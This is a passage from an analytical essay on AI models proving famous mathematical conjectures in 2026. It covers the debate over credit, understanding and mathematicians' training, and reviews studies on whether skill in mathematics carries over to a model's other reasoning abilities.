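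In this example, the solved problem was a sign of a new idea, as the medallists would expect, but the profession rewarded the solution far more than the idea. The Fields Medal is awarded in a similar way. Nobody yet understood most of the proofs in OpenAI's October results when the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told The Straits Times that a person who had produced those results would win "an instant Fields Medal".

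Doğan concludes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it. This is a good reply to anyone who blames only the companies, which pursued a goal that mathematicians had already set. But it makes the medallists' warning more urgent, because a profession that already overvalued theorems is badly prepared for a time when they are easy to produce.

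### Understanding after the proof

AI systems have clearly made it possible to solve a problem without fully understanding the solution. The plainest example is the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, since even Levent Alpöge, who found it with Claude, has not mastered large parts of it. However, understanding can come later, as it did within two weeks for the quasi-Riemann proof. Mathematicians also shortened the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and soon used related techniques elsewhere.

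The medallists describe an idea spreading through talks, discussions and simplifications, ideally ending in a textbook that students can read. All of that happens after the first proof, and little of it depends on who or what found the proof, but it does require people willing to do the work. An ordinary theorem has at least one person who understands the proof and is eager to explain it, while most of the October results had no such person.

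AI can also help explain proofs, as GPT-6 Astra did when Dana Moshkovitz read the Unique Games proof. But the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said in June that AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way" and that it takes a lot of effort to be sure a proof is right (Johnson 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the models' weakness is understanding, by which he means that they work on a problem without a broader programme that would explain why it is worth solving.

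Better models may fix much of this. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay fundamentally limited in other ways. If models learn to explain proofs well, students could end up understanding more mathematics than they do now. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) defends this hope while assuming that AI will soon be better than people at nearly everything in mathematics. He also thinks human understanding could plausibly stall unless academic institutions adapt. So the claim that AI solves problems without understanding is true when a problem is first solved, but how long it stays true depends on what people do next.

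### Rushed papers, missing credit and lost training

The evidence of rushed papers is strong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler paper and Dor Minzer's paper on 4-to-1 games both came out before they were properly written. Bessis describes another problem with announcing early. He once stated a new theorem on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. He later realised that his announcement had removed anyone else's reason to write it. A company that announces hundreds of results and moves on leaves others the same dull job of writing out proofs, with even less credit for doing it.

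The medallists are also right that credit is missing, although companies can repair this. When mathematicians complained in August about OpenAI's paper on non-sofic groups, a spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates. Human mathematicians do correct their references. But most of GPT-6 Astra's solutions in the third round of First Proof lacked adequate citations, so leaving citations to the model isn't enough. Henry Wilton, another of those who sent reactions in October, objects that OpenAI names no human authors and sends nothing to journals. A reader who notices that a reference is missing then has no particular mathematician to ask about it.

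Lost training is potentially the most serious harm and the hardest to measure. Gowers illustrates what is at stake with a story from when he was about 11. He wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that no two positive cubes add up to a cube. If that is true, the difference between two neighbouring cubes can never be a cube, so he wrote out the differences, then the differences between those, and so on:

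| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the rows always end in a constant, and that for nth powers the constant is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which for cubes is 6. This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, but when he studied such sequences later, he understood them much better than he would have without those hours of play.

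The medallists make the same point about doctoral students, whose supervisors often choose problems to develop their skills. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years before Gowers tried it, but Gowers learned just as much as he would have from an unsolved problem, because he didn't know about the proof and wasn't trying to publish. A doctoral student usually has to produce something new, so AI reduces the career reward for working on a problem more than it reduces what the student learns. If universities gave credit for that learning, much of the training could survive.

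It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from companies using open problems as benchmarks. If OpenAI had never tried its internal models on famous conjectures, anyone could have done so once the models became public, as Dave Anderson did with a list of problems in his field. The benchmark race speeds up the change and makes the papers worse. Stopping it would give mathematicians some months to prepare, which may be worth a lot, but it wouldn't prevent a capable public model from solving a student's thesis problem.

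### Calls to refuse, and the replies

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) introduced itself the day after the declaration with a promise to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Its founders had begun preparing it before the Navier–Stokes news. Members publicly promise not to work for commercial AI companies, even as advisers, and not to publish mathematical text that a model generated. They can also promise not to use AI in research at all. The Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page listed 808 people in early October, 532 of whom had made this optional promise. By 21 October the figures were 1,008 and 654, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). About a third of the members therefore have not ruled out using AI in research.

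AHM went further than the medallists in condemning the October release. It rejected the idea that the release advanced mathematics and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson notes that many people mocked that sentence online. He imagines Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of unexplained formulas, who had asked for all these identities. The joke undercuts the complaint, since mathematicians rarely wait to be asked before proving something. But the example also supports the association's larger case, because Hardy could talk to Ramanujan and work with him for years, and mathematicians then spent decades proving and understanding what he left behind.

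Aaronson objects mainly that open problems are open to anyone, and that a ban on solving them with AI would serve mathematicians' careers rather than the public. András Juhász of Oxford makes a similar argument in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits he fears for his own job, but thinks many of the recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of research. In his view, nobody should keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

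This is a convincing argument against a permanent ban. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worth having, the public shouldn't have to wait for it so that a few specialists can keep trying. But mathematicians' careers matter to the public more than the objection suggests. If young people stop training as mathematicians because they see no future in it, there may be too few experts in thirty years to judge what the machines produce. Aaronson also wants mathematicians and computer scientists to hold the companies to account, above all for the pace and safety of AI development.

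The companies have responded to the declaration mostly through their actions. OpenAI followed part of the advice from AGMAI, the independent advisory group, but declined to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. Nguyen's essay gave his own views and was not Google DeepMind's reply. Ten weeks after the declaration, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a readable explanation. If the declaration was meant to change how AI companies publish mathematics, it had achieved little by then.

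### Comparing the remedies

The proposed remedies address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better citations, disclosure of AI use, peer review | Credit and reliability | Companies can ignore it |
| Publishing prompts, costs and failed attempts | Estimates of what models can do | Doesn't help anyone understand a proof |
| Funding people to explain AI proofs | Understanding | New proofs may arrive faster than people can read them |
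| Delaying releases | Quality of papers | A company that waits may lose priority |
| Refusing to work with AI companies | Mathematicians' independence | The companies need few mathematicians |
| Changing how universities hire and promote | Training and exposition | Slow, and hard to judge fairly |

Disclosure is the easiest of these, because a company already has the information. It would correct the reporting bias that makes announcements hard to interpret, but a full list of failed attempts wouldn't make the Unique Games proof easier to read.

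For understanding, money matters more. AGMAI says that a company which releases proofs nobody understands must take responsibility for making sure that understanding follows, and should help to pay for it. Suppose one specialist needed three months to understand and explain each of OpenAI's 372 results. That would take

372 × 3 / 12 = 93 years of work

or $9.3 million at $100,000 a year. Finding the results probably cost less than half as much, even on the highest estimate of $4 million for computing. Explaining proofs may therefore cost more than producing them, though OpenAI could easily afford both. Finding enough specialists would be harder. AGMAI also insists that mathematicians, and not the companies, should direct this work, since a company would be tempted to pay for explanations of whatever made its model look best.

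Support for delaying results is limited. The Leiden group suggests that protecting mathematicians' values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", but this advice is for individual researchers choosing which tools to use. AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. Holding back a finished proof also does harm, because other people keep working on a solved problem and rumours spread. Minzer hurried because of a proof that OpenAI had not yet published. A company could instead publish the proof immediately and delay the publicity until a readable paper exists. This would fit AGMAI's request that companies stop treating mathematical results as marketing, but companies would then gain less from being first.

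Universities could do more about training than the companies can. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They propose that departments judge candidates more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, since a paper is no longer decisive evidence of what its author can do. This applies the medallists' argument to hiring, since a candidate's list of theorems, like a field's solved problems, has become a poor proxy for understanding. An hour of questions at a blackboard is harder to fake with AI than a paper, but it takes more of everyone's time and may favour people who think quickly in public.

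Mathematicians can also influence which results people admire. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) complains that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and urges them to decide what they want to happen. Lauren Williams of Harvard told Johnson that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that it probably isn't an interesting question. The companies rely on mathematicians' judgements about which questions are interesting when they pick famous problems. As Wilton writes of open problems, "The value they have is the value we have given them." If mathematicians gave more honour to whoever made a proof understandable, a solution without an explanation would impress their colleagues less. Investors and newspaper readers would take much longer to change their views, because they already know that the Riemann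 hypothesis is famous and will probably never read an explanation of its proof.

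## What success in mathematics says about a model's other abilities

A solved problem is evidence of how well a model reasons in general only if success in mathematics carries over to other reasoning, which is the fifth premise. This depends on construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A written exam on traffic rules is a valid test of whether someone knows the rules, but a much less valid test of whether they can drive. Likewise, a set of open conjectures could be an excellent test of proving theorems but a poor test of general reasoning.

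The premise combines two claims. The first is that models that are good at mathematics are also good at other things, which would make a mathematics score useful for comparing models. The second is that training on mathematics makes a model better at other things. The first can be true even if the second is false.

### Do mathematics scores predict other scores?

A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank in one subject is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares this pattern to general intelligence in people, who tend to do well on one mental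 test if they do well on others. In data on models from 2019 to 2025, all 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks studied were positively correlated.

The correlations don't show that mathematical ability causes the other abilities. Newer models have usually had more computing power, more data and more training in every subject, so they do better at nearly everything. Suppose that a model's mathematics score is g + m and its coding score is g + c, where g reflects general investment and m and c are unrelated to it and to each other. If m and c vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is

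Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(m))

The correlation is 0.8 if g varies four times as much as m, as it might among models released over several years. It drops to 0.2 if g varies only a quarter as much as m, as it might among models from a single season. In both cases, extra training that raised only m would not improve coding. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

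Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the variation between models accounts for about half of it. The largest weights in that sum are all positive. A second, much weaker pattern separates models that are good at operating computers and doing office tasks from models that are good at advanced mathematics and vision. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were at the computer and office end, and GPT-5 was at the mathematics and vision end.

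Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large shared component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all the tasks, so a company that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce similar correlations. The second pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. By June 2026, however, Claude Fable 5 led FrontierMath's Tier 4. It isn't clear from the scores whether Anthropic had started to invest in mathematics or its general improvements had carried over to mathematics.

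### Training a model on mathematics alone

To test the second claim, researchers take one model, train it only on mathematics and measure its other abilities before and after. The two main training methods are reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and imitation (supervised fine-tuning), in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved similarly in other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems in both ways. The worked solutions came from the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

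| Benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but 51.0 is the average of its four scores.)

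Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all three averages, while imitation more than halved the last one. The support for the premise is weaker than it looks, because two thirds of the gain in other reasoning from reinforcement learning came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that benchmark, the average gain in other reasoning was 9.5 points after reinforcement learning and about 1 point after imitation.

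With such a low starting score, the original model may often have failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could recognise. A later experiment makes this more likely. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and its average score on twelve general reasoning tasks rose from 33.8 to 43.8. Its score on one of them, MMLU-Pro, rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so blind guessing would score about 10%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model enough law and biology to explain that gain. It probably learned to work through a question and finish with a clear answer, which is useful but a smaller achievement than better reasoning. MMLU-Pro and two other tasks account for about four fifths of the average gain.

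The case against imitation has the same problem. After imitating solutions from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. A model that had only forgotten its general knowledge would still get about one question in ten right by guessing, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the score.

### What differs between imitation and reinforcement learning

Hou and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons had given imitation much less data than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while imitation used one correct solution. When they gave imitation as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on general reasoning. When they also added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, so that both methods had the same total, the two performed equally well. Wrong attempts may help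 because many of their steps are still right.

The larger sets also contained more of the rarer methods for solving a problem. The team had another model label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 methods in all. Models trained on more solutions used the rare methods more often on general questions, and answered more of those questions correctly with them.

The source of the solutions also mattered. The best mixture, with 90% of solutions from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, produced better general reasoning than reinforcement learning itself. So gains from imitation can carry over to other abilities just as well, but here obtaining most of the solutions required reinforcement learning first. In *ROSS* (2026), too, a model that imitated its own correct mathematics solutions improved at coding and at following instructions.

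Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly reversed the early result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Training Gemma to imitate worked solutions made it worse at everything they tested outside mathematics, perhaps because the solutions came from a Qwen model and suited Gemma less.

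They explain these results with a simplified theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that on a new task it would choose strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If mathematics training has rewarded A and B equally and never C, reinforcement learning eventually eliminates C and keeps the other two in their old proportions. The chance of choosing B becomes

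0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 37.5%

If only B works on the new task, the model has improved. If only C works, its chance of success has fallen from 20% to zero. Imitation strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions, so if all the solutions used A, the model loses both B and C. Real training is less extreme, but the theory explains how the same mathematics problems can help with one task and harm another.

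Transfer between subjects can also be uneven. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's score on MATH problems by about 20 points, whether it trained on mathematics or on another domain, such as puzzles. Its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it trained on those subjects. A rising mathematics score may therefore reflect almost any training in reasoning, and training on mathematics may not make a model better at puzzles.

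Other results are also mixed. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on mathematics failed at coding and that models fine-tuned on coding failed at mathematics, though some of them had no general pretraining and so had little else to build on. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that learned to prove theorems with the help of textbooks gained 4.5 points on questions about specialist knowledge but only 1.2 on applying systems of rules. The paper suggests that proof training may not prepare a model to follow a prescribed procedure exactly.

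Together, these experiments support a weak version of the premise. Training on mathematics often improves a model's other abilities but sometimes harms them, and the size of the effect depends on the model, the data and the task. The experiments used models with roughly 1 billion to 35 billion parameters. None of the leading companies seems to have published a comparison of one of its best models trained with and without mathematics.

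### Does a correct answer show sound reasoning?

A model that gets the right answers may still lack the ability that a company hopes will carry over to other tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that requires almost no mathematical knowledge. In a simple problem, a model might be given that A or B is true, that A implies C, and that B implies C. To prove C, it has to assume A and derive C, assume B and derive C again, then combine the two cases. The model writes the proof in a tiny formal language whose rules fit in a short prompt, and a program checks each step.

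OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly more than its larger relative o3. On ProofGrid it was consistently in the bottom half of 24 models, and on one proof-writing task it scored 6% against o3's 22%. Models that look alike on a saturated test can also turn out to be very different:

| Model | MATH-500 | A ProofGrid task in writing simple proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
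| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

Some of the failures come from unfamiliar notation, so the checking program tolerates small slips in form and finds the first real error in the logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the best models often plan a proof well but make mistakes when they write it out.

Researchers have found that models often write a step in a proof that they reject when shown the same step by itself. The models can recognise the error, but they don't apply the rule consistently in a longer argument. Correct final answers can hide this weakness, and so can allowing multiple attempts.

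A Lean proof can't contain an invalid step, so the argument behind the Riemann hypothesis has none. But Lean can reject thousands of bad steps before a model finds good ones. The finished proof shows that the model can reason soundly with a checker, and most other fields don't have one.

### Is mathematics a special case or an early sign?

People who expect that models' progress in mathematics won't carry over to other fields attribute it to how easy mathematical work is to check, both in training and when a model has to pick out a correct attempt. If this explains most of the progress, models should remain much weaker at work that only experienced people can judge.

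There is some evidence from AI safety research that success in mathematics doesn't guarantee good judgment about research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were fairly clear. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, which had led FrontierMath two months earlier, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was not clearly better than chance.

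Those who see success in mathematics as an early sign of broader ability point out that mathematics was supposed to be hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have accepted an AI solving a Millennium problem as a reason to panic. Aaronson has lost patience with people who respond to each new success by naming something else that AI can't yet do.

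The breadth of the mathematical results also supports this view. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. In the six months to December 2026, people and AI resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The table gives the solution rate per problem for each group.

| Rank of problem | Solved since May 2026 | Yearly rate since May 2026 | Yearly rate, 1975–2025 |
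|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 38% | 1.0% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 62% | 1.1% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 60% | 1.3% |

The rate isn't much lower near the top of the list, which is evidence against the suggestion, from Bloom's criticism of the early Erdős results, that AI is good only at neglected problems. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people found over the previous decade, so AI isn't relying on easily checked counterexamples either.

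The solutions were also cheap. For the nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates an average computing cost of $110, excluding Navier–Stokes and all failed attempts. If one attempt in eleven succeeds, as in OpenAI's October release, and failures cost the same as successes, the cost rises to about $1,200 per solution. Binder's low estimate of the human effort is 0.37 years of full-time research, or $37,000 at a salary of $100,000. If AI learns to do another kind of research this well, that research could quickly become cheap too.

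How far success in mathematics is evidence of a model's other abilities depends partly on whether the company achieved it by training the model specially for mathematics. Companies certainly do some such training, as DeepSeek did for R1 and Google DeepMind for AlphaProof, though OpenAI describes the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture as general-purpose. The publicity from a famous proof gives companies a reason to train more on mathematics, but the leading ones don't seem to have disclosed what share of their training goes to it, or whether that share has grown since 2025.

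Binder thinks that the models' mathematical skill is "largely a side effect" of spending that companies justify by coding and other profitable work. This is an inference, but it is plausible because training in other subjects raised mathematics scores in *When Domains Interact*. If it is right, the recent proofs are an example of transfer. But programs, like proofs, can often be checked automatically, so the transfer would be from one checkable subject to another.

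AI research is a better test of whether mathematical ability transfers more widely, because its experiments are slow and their results noisy. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so programming skill matters less. Each run can use up to 40 hours on an H100, an AI chip. The study compares the models with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts.

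Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. Because there were only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not shown a similar acceleration over the same period.

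Both trends are possible because each extra hour of computing adds less to the score. Suppose an expert scores 50 after 10 hours of computing, 54 after 20 and 56 after 40. A model that reaches 56 after 20 hours is twice as efficient as the expert, even if its final score is only 57. The three-month doubling is therefore a poor guide to how fast the research results are improving.

TasteVal still counts against the strongest form of the special-case view, because Opus 5.5 did well at work where each check requires an experiment that takes a lot of resources. But every task provides a problem to solve and a score to raise, so the benchmark doesn't test the ability to pick interesting problems, which Sherburn includes in the definition of research taste.

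*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a test in political science in which the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The famous mathematical results can't show whether models can choose good questions, because people had posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Erdős problems long before any model tried to solve them.
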